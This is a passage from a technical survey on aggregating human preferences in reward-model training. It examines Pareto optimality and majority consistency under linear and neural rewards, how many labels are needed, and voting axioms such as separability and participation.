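Each unit bends the reward along a line, so k units divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, and the reward is linear within each. The proof uses a target function with k sloping pieces, each steeper than the last, and puts so many candidates on each piece that at least three of them must share a region. Three points that don't lie on one line determine a linear function, so every optimal network must reproduce the slope of every piece. This takes all k units, so none can bend the reward between a candidate and its near-copy. The reward falls as either feature rises around that pair, so the copy,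 which has more of both features, gets the lower reward even though all the voters prefer it.

The proof for networks needs the limit on the parameters, because without it the proof can't rule out a very steep step between the two copies. A polynomial's loss is convex in its coefficients, so a minimum inside a bounded region is also the overall minimum. That argument doesn't apply to a network because its loss isn't convex in its weights.

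Hollender and Kraiczy claim only that Pareto optimality (PO) fails for networks, but their instance also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC). One group of voters forms a majority, so its ranking is the PMC ranking, and a single unit computing max(0, x) reproduces that ranking.

They conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen embeddings, and to transformers, the architecture of current language models, again with limits on the parameters. The proved result concerns networks that are small relative to the data. At width 10, the construction has 1,683 candidates and the network has 41 parameters, whereas reward models built on language models usually have far more parameters than training comparisons. A network that can fit every training candidate separately behaves like free rewards on those candidates, so PO holds for them if the data contain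 all the comparisons.

### Feasible rankings while the features move

When a network ends in a linear layer with weights θ, its reward for candidate c is ⟨θ, φ(c)⟩, where φ(c) is the feature vector that the earlier layers compute. Training those layers changes the candidates' feature vectors, which changes which rankings are feasible.

In the earlier example with a, b and c at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no linear reward could put b first. If training adds a second feature, equal to s > 0 for b and 0 for a and c, then θ = (0, 1) puts b first. Its lead is only s, and no other θ of length 1 gives it a larger lead over both a and c. One small update can therefore make a ranking feasible long before a θ of ordinary length can produce it with a clear margin.

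Conversely, a voter's ranking that was feasible under the old features may be infeasible under the new ones, in which case LCPO is no longer guaranteed to return an output.

The linear programs need frozen features because the condition ⟨θ, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩ ≥ η is linear in θ only while φ(a) and φ(b) are constants. If the weights behind φ were also variables, the condition would contain products of unknowns. A developer could train the network in the usual way, freeze every layer except the last, and then solve for the last layer with LCPO or a program with slack. Nasipuri and colleagues tested only this final step, on embeddings from a pretrained model.

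### Routes into gradient training

The other constructions can be used directly in gradient training, because their objectives are sums over pairs and the gradient can be estimated from a small batch of pairs. Their proponents have tested them to very different degrees.

| Construction | Change to training | Tests by its proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts | Relabel the pairs once | None by Xiao and colleagues |
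| Sigmoid loss | Replace the loss function | Free rewards, on synthetic data and game results |
| Penalty on required pairs | Add a term for each pair | Linear rewards on frozen embeddings, as part of LP3 |
| Equal-length comparisons | Divide each reward gap by the distance between features | None by Hollender and Kraiczy; Xie and colleagues tested a related weighting for accuracy |

Relabelling keeps more of its theoretical results than the other methods when the reward model is a neural network. The PMC proof for the majority loss requires only that some available reward produces the majority ranking and can be scaled up without limit, which a network with an unrestricted final layer allows. The ln 2 test and the PMC argument for the sigmoid loss also still apply. However, gradient descent on a network may fail to find the minimum, even for the majority loss.

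A separate penalty for unanimous pairs could be added, but the four candidates above show that its effect depends on the lead it requires. With δ = 0.001 and a required lead of 0.1 for a′ over a, a linear reward must have θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 100. The best such fit puts b about 7.7 above c, although two of the three voters prefer c. If the required lead is instead one tenth of the distance between the two candidates, the best fit is about (0.26, −0.12), which gives the majority's complete ranking of c, b, a′, a.

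The penalty's weight also needs care because it depends on δ. If all the votes on an ordinary pair have a total weight of 1, the penalty on the unanimous pair needs a weight of about 7 here, and about 70 if δ is ten times smaller. Dividing the penalty by the distance between the two responses removes this dependence, and a weight of about 0.01 is then enough for any small δ. With a network, the developer should measure the distance in a separate, fixed embedding, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by moving the two responses closer together.

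Reweighting is harder to maintain when the features change during training, because an update can change the direction and length of every difference vector. The developer can correct lengths within each batch but has to remeasure the balance of directions as training proceeds. The theorem behind this approach assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover this procedure.

### A small excess loss can hide a wrong ranking

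In a 2026 ICML paper, Mohri and Zhong ask whether reducing a neural network's training loss also reduces its ranking errors. They measure both as an excess over the best achievable in the model class. The excess loss is the model's loss minus the lowest loss in the class, and the excess error is its share of misranked pairs minus the lowest share in the class.

Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem, mentioned earlier with sigmoid losses, concerns classes that can rank any single pair correctly but give some pairs only tiny reward gaps. Suppose the data contain only one such pair, and the largest gap the class can give it is 0.01. A model that gives both responses the same reward has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best model has a loss of at least 0.688. The first model's excess loss is therefore at most 0.005, but it gets the only pair wrong because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as an error,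 so no bound based on excess loss can rule out an error rate of 100 per cent.

The loss does not approach zero in this example. Mohri and Zhong's plain-language summary describes a model that appears "to perform perfectly on the surrogate" while misranking responses, but its performance is perfect only relative to the best available model. A misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by ln 2. With an average loss of 0.007, therefore, at most about 1 per cent of the pairs are misranked.

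Mohri and Zhong consider the assumption natural for neural networks, but it excludes networks whose final-layer weights can grow without limit. If such a network can rank a pair correctly, scaling up those weights makes the gap between the two rewards arbitrarily large. They rely on this themselves when they prove that driving the logistic loss to zero eliminates ranking errors, provided the data are finite and consistent and the model can rank them correctly.

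Their remedy is to demand a lead. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ, the excess error would be at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ. A continuous network can't do this if its preference between two responses changes as the prompt varies, because the gap has to pass through zero. They therefore shift the loss instead, replacing ℓ(−Δ) with ℓ(γ − Δ), where Δ is the winner's lead. The excess error is then at most

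(excess shifted loss)/ℓ(γ) + A,

ignoring two correction terms that vanish when the data contain a single pair. The last term, A, measures how far the class falls short of the required lead. In the one-pair example with γ = 1, A is about 0.994 and the first term is 0.006, so the bound still allows an error rate of 100 per cent. Shifting the loss therefore guarantees nothing for the pairs that cause the negative result. It gives useful bounds only when the model can produce leads of about γ.

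A fixed γ also requires a clear lead even when two responses mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong make the required lead proportional to the distance between the responses in an embedding, much like the scaled penalty above. They apply this to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons and derives each response's reward from how much training has changed that response's probability. They compare their version, SA-DPO, with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

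| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar responses | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, dissimilar responses | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The gains are small except on the most ambiguous pairs. An automatic judge also preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's in 58.5 per cent of comparisons. These are the only tests of the method on full language models, and they measure accuracy on individual labels, not PO or PMC.

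A synthetic test with 100 pairs of nearly identical responses is harder to interpret. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO with 0.003, a difference Mohri and Zhong attribute to relaxed margins. But plain DPO has no margin to relax, and the reported gap between the paired responses was larger under SA-DPO (6.32) than under DPO (1.70).

They also recommend losses that grow faster than the logistic loss on badly misranked pairs. With a required lead of 1 on Anthropic's human preference data, DPO reached 71.6 per cent accuracy and a cubic hinge loss reached 99.7 per cent. Human labels are noisy, so the higher figure probably reflects how well the model fitted its training pairs. These losses also give large errors even more influence, while the rules that count disagreements aim to give them less.

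### Finer features and voting cycles

Features also determine which responses the reward can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, compare a reward's logistic loss with that of a predictor that knows the exact vote share on every pair. They prove that the excess is the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss is the information lost when the features merge different responses. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the vote shares visible through the features and the shares the reward predicts.

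In their example, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by two votes to one. A single binary feature merges two of the responses. The merged pair's votes against the third average to a tie, so a constant reward fits them and the agreement cost is zero. Adding a second feature separates all three responses and removes the embedding loss, but no single reward fits the cycle. If both members of each pair are drawn at random, the excess loss is about 0.038 in both cases, but adding the second feature changes it from entirely embedding loss to entirely agreement cost.

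Refining the features never raises the lowest achievable loss, because any reward that can be built on coarser features can also be built on finer ones. Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the richest features can be worse than intermediate ones. In their experiments on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, so some of the rewards must have fallen short of the best fit.

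They also alternate between fitting the reward, updating the features and shifting the responses towards high reward. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. The total loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data. This result applies to repeated rounds of training and not to ordinary reward training, which uses a fixed dataset and so doesn't shift the responses.

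If the network merges two responses by giving them identical features, no final layer can rank one above the other. PO is then impossible to satisfy when every voter prefers the same one. Merging can also hide a majority cycle, so PMC may apply to the merged groups even though it imposed nothing on the individual responses.

### Unseen responses

When features are fixed and rewards are linear, a check on the training candidates also covers some new pairs. A linear reward that ranks the training pairs correctly also correctly ranks any pair whose difference vector is a positive combination of theirs, since linear voters' preferences carry over in the same way. In the four-candidate example, any linear reward that ranks a′ above a must also rank a new response at (1, 1) above a, because the two difference vectors point in the same direction.

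The quadratic reward that repaired PO on those candidates may still violate it on new ones. It has five adjustable coefficients and only three reward differences to match, so infinitely many quadratics reach the same minimum loss. Some of them satisfy PO on every training candidate but rank a new response at (1, 1) below a, which violates PO because all the voters prefer the new response. A large network can also reach the minimum loss with many different reward functions, and which one it learns depends on the optimiser and regularisation.

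Limiting how fast the reward can change gives a weaker, local guarantee. Suppose the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance in a fixed embedding and scores a above b by g. Then every response closer than g/(2K) to a ranks above every response closer than that to b. If a and b are near-copies at distance δ, g is at most Kδ, so this radius is at most δ/2. The guarantee is weakest for the close pairs that ordinary losses tend to get wrong. It also covers only the reward, and voters who agreed about a and b may disagree about nearby responses.

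## How much preference data the rules need

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the developer knows how the voters divide on every pair. In practice, the developer has only a sample of labels, and what they must be able to infer from it depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the labels must establish |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or sigmoid loss | Nothing about any single pair, because the fit pools scattered labels |
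| Majority loss, LP2, LP3 | The winner of each pair used in training |
| LCPO | The winner of every pair, and which pairs are unanimous |
| Averaging the voters' vectors | Each voter's own preferences, from labels linked to that voter |

A Bradley–Terry model can be fit with one label per pair because all the labels are used to estimate the same parameters θ. A majority rule depends on which option most people prefer in each pair, and a single label records only one person's choice.

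### Finding the majority's side

Suppose a share 1/2 + γ of the population prefers a to b, and the developer asks n people drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, limits the probability that b gets at least half of the votes to e^(−2nγ²). To keep this probability below δ,

n = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²)

votes are enough. For a 55–45 split and an error of 1 per cent, that is 922 votes. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation puts the true requirement at about 540. On either calculation, halving γ quadruples the number of votes.

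Ten responses form 45 pairs. To keep the chance of any wrong verdict below 1 per cent, the developer can allow each pair 1/45 of that chance, which raises the requirement for a 55–45 split to 1,683 votes per pair.

| Split on every pair | Votes for one pair | Votes per pair for all 45 | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 58 | 106 | 4,770 |
| 60–40 | 231 | 421 | 18,945 |
| 55–45 | 922 | 1,683 | 75,735 |
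| 51–49 | 23,026 | 42,060 | 1,892,700 |

The same people can judge all the pairs, since the calculation needs independent votes only within a pair. But a developer doesn't know in advance how the votes on each pair will split, and a pair close to 50–50 can use up any budget of votes. If such pairs are left out, PMC is no longer guaranteed, but the resulting errors contradict only narrow majorities.

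If the population splits 55–45 on each of 45 pairs and 101 people vote on each pair, the majority vote will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, or on about seven pairs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 45 results are right is about one in 2,000.

Each wrong verdict takes a point from one candidate's Copeland score and gives it to another. When the true majorities rank ten candidates consistently, the scores run from 9 down to 0 in steps of one, so a wrong verdict between neighbours swaps them. If the top candidate wrongly loses to the last one, its score falls to 8, tying it with the second, and LCPO's tie-break may decide which comes first. This verdict also creates a cycle, so LP1 drops every majority constraint that isn't unanimous. The majority loss can no longer approach zero, because no θ satisfies all the verdicts.

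A reward that generalises across prompts can need far fewer votes per comparison. In the earlier colour example with thousands of prompts, one vote per comparison puts red first, although three people in five prefer blue. If a small random panel votes on each comparison and only its majority verdict is kept, blue's share of wins against either rival rises from 60 per cent to 65 with panels of three and to 68 with panels of five. The fit ranks colours by their average share of wins, and blue comes first once its share exceeds two thirds, so panels of five are enough here but panels of three are not.

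### Why a sample can't confirm unanimity

A sample of votes can't prove that a preference is unanimous, however many of them agree, though one dissenting vote disproves it. If 1 per cent of the population disagree, the probability that 299 random votes all agree is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 299 agreeing votes therefore show only that less than 1 per cent of the population disagree, and five agreeing votes show only that less than about 45 per cent do. The deliberation data used to test LP2 and LP3 came from groups of five, so a group's unanimous preference on a pair is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

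The difficulty disappears when the sample includes every voter. For example, a developer who uses five written principles as voters can collect a label for each principle on every pair.

Small samples can make a divided population look unanimous. If people split 60–40 on a pair, three sampled votes will all agree 28 per cent of the time, including 6 per cent of the time when they all favour the minority's choice. Across 45 such pairs, a developer would find about thirteen false Pareto constraints, roughly three of which contradict the majority. These false constraints do more damage than wrong verdicts, because LCPO enforces unanimous pairs before it considers any Copeland score, and returns nothing if those pairs conflict.

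Larger samples have the opposite problem, because a single mistaken label removes a true constraint. If annotators mislabel 1 per cent of comparisons, a truly unanimous pair has a 37 per cent chance of still looking unanimous after 100 votes, and a 5 per cent chance after 299. Once the constraint is gone, LCPO treats the pair as an ordinary majority win, which it may reverse. With only one label per person, we can't tell whether 1 per cent of people disagree or everyone agrees but mislabels 1 per cent of the time. Asking the dissenters again might show which is true.

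One repair is to enforce every preference with support above some threshold q below 100 per cent. If q is too low, the enforced preferences can contradict one another. A safe value follows from the certificate of conflict described earlier, in which weighted difference vectors add up to zero. Let k be the smaller of the number of features and the number of candidates minus one. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result on convex sets, any conflicting set of preferences has a conflicting subset of at most k + 1. Every voter with a linear reward must disagree with at least one preference in this subset, so they can't all have support above k/(k + 1). Any q of at least k/(k + 1) is therefore safe. For ten candidates, 90 per cent is enough. With 2,000 candidates and 768 features, the threshold is 99.87 per cent, which is again close to unanimity.

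The data requirement is manageable for ten responses. Suppose the developer collects 100 labels per pair and enforces a preference when at least 96 agree. A pair on which annotators agree unanimously, but 1 per cent of labels are recorded wrongly, meets this threshold 99.7 per cent of the time, while a pair on which 10 per cent of labels are expected to disagree meets it about 2 per cent of the time.

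### What the theory of noisy rankings adds

The best-known statistical results on how many noisy comparisons it takes to recover a ranking concern counting wins. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) asked when standard methods converge to an optimal ranking, one with the least pairwise disagreement. They proved that Borda counting and the Bradley–Terry fit with free scores both do so under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. In effect, the condition requires the winner of each direct contest to also have the higher average win rate. (Duchi and colleagues use the same name for a different condition.) The earlier five-voter profile violates this requirement because a beats b directly but has the lower average win rate, so more data makes both methods more certain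 to contradict the majority.

Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, found that the sample sizes in Rajkumar and Agarwal's bounds for counting were at least an order of magnitude too high, and supplied sharper ones. They rank m candidates by total comparisons won, where a random number of votes falls on each pair, and make no assumption about the probabilities behind the votes. Let C be the expected number of comparisons per candidate. If the average win rates of neighbours in the ranking differ by at least

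8√(ln m / C),

counting recovers the whole ranking with a probability of at least 1 − m^(−13). Shah and Wainwright also proved that no method can succeed on all such problems with gaps smaller by more than a constant factor. As with a single majority, halving the gap quadruples the data.

This optimality applies to ranking responses by average win rate, which gives Borda's order, not Copeland's. When the two orders coincide, either method can require fewer votes. The table shows how many votes per pair each method needs to rank ten responses correctly with 99 per cent probability, estimated with a normal approximation.

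| Preferences | Majority verdicts | Total wins |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent hold one ranking, 45 per cent its reverse | 1,220 | 4,600 |
| Bradley–Terry, with neighbours splitting 55–45 | 930 | 210 |

In the first case, two neighbouring responses do equally well against every other response, so their average win rates differ by only about one percentage point. Only the direct comparison between them helps to separate them, and counting total wins adds noise to it. In the second case, the better neighbour also does better against every other response, so all the comparisons help to separate the two, but majority verdicts discard that information.

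A developer can get most of the saving in the second row without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula, because it comes from pooling each candidate's results. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) proves that assuming such a formula reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor when the pairwise probabilities stay away from zero.

For PMC, the natural assumption is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the pairwise majorities form a ranking. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) constructs an estimator that needs only this assumption and allows many pairs to have no comparisons. Transitivity can also reduce the number of votes needed when the developer chooses pairs one at a time. Sorting ten responses takes at most 22 verdicts. With a 55–45 split and a total error of 1 per cent, each verdict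 needs 1,540 votes, for a total of 33,880 instead of 75,735. However, the sorting procedure won't detect cycles in the majorities, because it assumes there are none.

*Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2015) shows that when pairwise preferences contain cycles, the usual counting and fitting methods can fail to put a Condorcet winner or the candidates with the highest Copeland score on top. It gives other methods that provably rank Condorcet winners and several other kinds of winner at the top, with bounds on the number of samples. If only the top position matters, adaptive sampling helps further. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two of K candidates to compare and incurs regret for picking inferior ones. After T comparisons, the learner's regret is of order K log T, compared with K² log T for earlier methods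 without restrictive assumptions.

None of these results covers linear rewards. A developer can use them to estimate the inputs to LCPO or the linear programs, but those rules must then find a feasible ranking.

### Learning the average reward

Other work measures success by average reward, and one of its results seems to be a problem for any loss that uses disagreement. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide the population into types, each of which has its own reward function and chooses between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They study direct training methods such as DPO. The target is the language model that maximises the average reward across types minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They call a loss consistent if its minimiser converges to this target as the data grow, which is a statistical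 property unrelated to PMC.

Anonymous labels can't determine how responses rank by average reward, even in unlimited numbers. They show only vote shares, and the same shares can arise from different average-reward rankings. DPO ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on how often each response appears in comparisons. Using rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing these frequencies could reorder the options in 306 of 1,519 questions.

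If every type labels every pair, the unanimous samples alone are enough to construct a consistent loss. When type u values a above b by g_u, the probability that all types choose a is e^(Σg_u) times the probability that all choose b. The choices in unanimous samples therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward gap is the number of types times the average gap. Fitting that model recovers the average reward.

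The loss ignores every sample with a dissenting vote. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with four or more types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the trained model and the starting model must also discard these samples. Many combinations of individual gaps have the same average, and the expected slope of the loss must be zero at that average for all of them, which forces the loss to be flat on every mixed vote.

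The number of labels needed for one usable sample grows quickly with the number of types. Four types that are each nearly indifferent agree on one pair in eight, so a usable sample takes about 32 labels. Ten such types agree on one pair in 512, which raises the number to about 5,120.

Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on preferences from three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The consistent loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for direct training. They redrew the three votes on each pair until all agreed, and the comparison does not count the discarded labels.

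The theorem implies that with five types the majority loss can't be consistent for the average reward, because it treats a three-to-two vote as a win. That doesn't count against using the loss to satisfy PMC, since a split vote is still informative about the majority even when it is useless for estimating the average. For example, if three types prefer a by 1 and two prefer b by 4, the majority favours a but the average favours b.

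The problem with anonymous labels also affects majorities when voters are noisy. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer a and choose it 55 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent strongly prefer b and choose a only 5 per cent of the time. Then a gets 35 per cent of the votes. The sample sizes above guarantee that the developer finds the majority of votes, which here favours b, even though most people prefer a. Repeated labels from the same people would show that the majority of votes and the majority of people differ.

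A developer who knows only which pairs of labels come from the same annotator can use them to estimate how much the types disagree and approximately correct DPO to reflect the average reward. To get consistency without discarding data, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and relabelling the dataset with the result. This requires extra training and storage for every type.

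### Filling in each voter's missing comparisons

Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a vector to each annotator's labels, which applies this approach at the individual level. The number of labels each annotator must supply depends mainly on the number of features.

An annotator's k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k rankings, so the number of feasible rankings sets a minimum on how many questions the annotator must answer in the worst case. With two features, at most 90 rankings of ten candidates are feasible, and the minimum is seven questions. With three features, at most 1,742 are feasible, and the minimum is eleven. With nine or more features in general position, all 3,628,800 rankings are feasible, and the minimum is 22, the same as for sorting without features.

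Inference about responses that the annotator hasn't seen takes many more labels. With 768 features, the difference vectors of fewer than 768 labelled pairs can't span the feature space. If a new pair's difference vector lies outside their span, some θ fits all the labels and ranks the first response higher, while another fits them equally well and ranks the second higher. The prediction then depends on how the fitting method chooses between them, usually by favouring a short θ. Learning shared directions from pooled data, as in Luo and colleagues' method, reduces the number of labels needed from each annotator. Grouping annotators into types also spreads the labelling among them, provided that the developer can tell who belongs to which type.

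Errors in the inferred preferences affect majorities much less than unanimity. If each inferred preference is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, a 55–45 split becomes 54–46, and the Hoeffding requirement for one pair rises from 922 voters to 1,440. But a unanimous preference among 100 voters remains unanimous in the inferred data with a probability of only 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. With five voters, the probability is 59 per cent. LCPO run on such rankings would lose almost all of its Pareto constraints with a large electorate. Averaging the fitted vectors to approximate a point in the cone of voter vectors requires less precision in each voter's vector, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors shared by all the fits, such as those from a common bias toward short vectors, do not cancel.

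## Axioms that these rules give up

Each rule designed to restore PO or PMC violates other axioms, and most of the violations follow from a simple argument. Suppose m candidates are located at the unit vectors of m-dimensional space. Then θ can give each candidate any reward, so every ranking is feasible. Copeland's ranking respects all unanimous preferences, so LCPO returns it. LCPO therefore violates any axiom that Copeland's rule violates, on the same profile with the candidates at unit vectors. Ge and colleagues use this argument for separability, but it works for any axiom.

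The argument can show that a rule fails an axiom but not that it satisfies one, since an axiom that holds when every ranking is feasible can fail when some are not. It also applies to other rules. At unit vectors, linear Kemeny becomes the ordinary Kemeny rule, and each candidate's reward can vary independently under the logistic majority loss, which therefore produces the Copeland order when no pair is tied.

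### Merging two groups of annotators

Copeland's rule fails separability, because two groups of voters can each yield the same ranking but a different one together. Ge and colleagues show this with seven candidates and eight voters:

| Group | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Five voters | agdefbc, bacedgf, baedfgc, cefgbad, dcfgbea |
| Three voters | adbfcge, baedcgf, caebfgd |

The Copeland scores are:

| Voters | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
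|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Group of three | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With alphabetical tie-breaking, both groups yield the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g. Together they put b first.

The odd result comes from the group of five, where four voters prefer b to a but b loses to f and g by three votes to two. Copeland's rule counts each of these narrow defeats as heavily as the clear win over a. The group of three unanimously prefers b to f and g, which reverses both defeats when the groups merge, and b then beats every other candidate by five votes to three.

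A developer who buys labels from two suppliers could therefore run LCPO on each pool, get the same ranking twice, and find a different response on top after combining the pools. The separate results are a poor guide to the reward learned from the combined data, so the developer has to add up the votes on each pair and run LCPO again.

The slack program LP2 fails on the same votes. Suppose the seven candidates are on a line, with a at 7, b at 6 and so on down to g at 1, and η is at most 1. For each group, every required pair agrees with alphabetical order, so a positive θ satisfies them all without slack and LP2 returns that order. Among all eight voters together, b is a Condorcet winner, and LP2 must rank it first.

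### Rules that keep separability

Linear Kemeny, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest reversed votes, satisfies separability because the count for a merged group is the sum of the counts for its parts. In the example above, Kemeny's rule puts b first for the group of five and a first for the group of three, so separability doesn't constrain the merged result.

Linear Kemeny gives up PO, which ordinary Kemeny satisfies even without requiring unanimity. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) proves that, with n candidates, every Kemeny ranking places x above y if more than a share 1 − 1/n of the voters prefer x. For twenty candidates, this threshold is 95 per cent. In the twenty-candidate example of linear Kemeny's failure, the rule does not rank x above y even though every voter prefers x.

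Linear Kemeny loses separability if we repair it by allowing only rankings that respect unanimous preferences, as LCPO does. Ge and colleagues show this with the same twenty candidates. All six voters in that example prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, so the restricted rule has to put 1 above 2. The six voters' own rankings then tie for the fewest reversals, and we can suppose that the tie-break picks the first voter's. In a second group, two voters submit that same ranking, and a third puts 2 above 1 but follows the first group's majority in every other block.

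| Ranking | Reversals, six voters | Reversals, three voters | Reversals, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first voter's, with 1 above 2 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 2 above 1, other blocks in the first group's majority order | 24, but not allowed | 8 | 32 |

Each group yields the first voter's ranking. In the merged group, one voter's dissent removes the constraint that candidate 1 rank above candidate 2, and the other ranking wins. Candidate 2 then comes first even though eight of the nine voters put candidate 1 first, so the restricted rule also fails majority consistency.

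Ge and colleagues also apply LCPO's method of filling positions to plurality scores, which count how many voters rank each candidate first. Their leximax plurality rule puts the highest-scoring candidate first, which is always feasible because some voter ranked that candidate first. It then fills each later position with the highest-scoring remaining candidate that can feasibly take it. They prove that this rule satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. For separability, suppose a candidate outscores the rule's choice for some position in the merged group. It must then outscore that choice in at least one of the two original groups, where it didn't get the position because no feasible ranking allowed it.

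A plurality score ignores most of each ballot. With seven candidates, a voter's first choice settles only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons. If 40 per cent of voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, another 35 per cent rank *b*, *c*, *a* and 25 per cent rank *c*, *b*, *a*, plurality ranks *a* first, although 60 per cent rank it last. The majority order is *b*, *c*, *a*, so leximax plurality fails PMC. It also fails PO, because candidates that nobody ranks first all score zero and the tie-break can order them against a unanimous preference. With 2,000 candidates and 50 voters, at least 1,950 candidates would score zero, so the tie-break would largely determine the reward.

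### The Young–Levenglick theorem

When every ranking is feasible, a classic theorem explains why Kemeny's rule is the natural choice for a developer who wants separability and majority rule. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, which appeared in a journal the following year, consider rules that return a set of rankings, usually with one member but with more when there are ties. They impose three conditions:

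- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike.
- Consistency: if the sets for two separate groups of voters overlap, the set for the combined group is exactly the overlap.
- The Condorcet property: if a majority prefers a to b, no returned ranking has b immediately above a. If a and b tie, swapping them wherever they are neighbours in a returned ranking gives another returned ranking.

Kemeny's rule is the only rule that satisfies all three. Borda and plurality are consistent but lack the Condorcet property. Copeland's rule has neither property. For the group of five above, it ranks a immediately above b, although four of the five votes rank b above a.

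Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, calls this Condorcet property non-standard. It is stronger than PMC. If a majority ranking exists, any other ranking must order two neighbours against the majority, so the property excludes it. PMC doesn't constrain profiles without a majority ranking, so the theorem doesn't show that Kemeny is the only neutral and consistent rule satisfying PMC.

The theorem also does not hold for linear rewards. Kemeny's rule has the Condorcet property because swapping two adjacent candidates changes only the comparison between them, so a ranking can always be improved by swapping neighbours if a majority prefers the opposite order. With linear rewards, there may be no reward function that produces the swapped ranking. In the twenty-candidate example, linear Kemeny ranks candidate 2 immediately above candidate 1, although all six voters prefer 1.

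Consistency also promises less than a developer might expect, because it applies only when two groups agree on an entire ranking. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule for choosing winners can be consistent and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. For example, take two groups:

- ten voters, of whom four rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a and three rank c, a, b;
- five voters, of whom three rank a, c, b and two rank c, a, b.

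Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c for the ten voters and a, c, b for the five, so a comes first in both groups. Among all fifteen voters, c beats both a and b by eight votes to seven, so Kemeny's rule puts c first. Linear Kemeny prevents such a reversal when both groups produce the same ranking, but two annotator pools ranking thousands of candidates will almost never do so, and in practice the rule offers little protection. Plurality and Borda do prevent it, because a candidate's combined score is the sum of its scores from each pool.

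### When an extra ballot backfires

Participation requires that voting never gives a voter an outcome they like less than the one they would get by abstaining. If x comes first without the voter and y comes first with them, the voter must not prefer x to y.

Copeland's rule fails the participation axiom with four candidates. Suppose two voters rank c, a, b, d, one ranks a, b, d, c and one ranks b, d, c, a. Candidate a beats b and d, so it scores 2. Candidate c beats a but ties with b and d, so it scores 1, as does b, and a wins. If a fifth voter then ranks a, c, b, d, this vote breaks both of c's ties in its favour. Candidate c now beats all three rivals and wins, so the fifth voter has made their favourite lose by voting.

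LCPO behaves the same way at unit vectors. Annotators are unlikely to stay away for strategic reasons, but the example also shows that adding a ranking with *a* at the top can make *a* lose first place under LCPO. Winner monotonicity, which LCPO satisfies, doesn't prevent this because it concerns a voter who moves *a* up in an existing ranking.

Switching to another majority rule is unlikely to restore participation. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) recounts Moulin's 1988 proof that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner violates participation. The theorem applies directly to LP2's rewards with slack. It also applies to linear Kemeny and the logistic majority loss on the unit vectors, where both always put a Condorcet winner first. It does not cover rules that satisfy only PMC. Leximax plurality satisfies participation because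 a new ballot raises only the score of that voter's favourite.

### Near-duplicate responses

Two candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Independence of clones requires that adding a clone of an existing candidate doesn't change who comes first, except that one clone may replace another.

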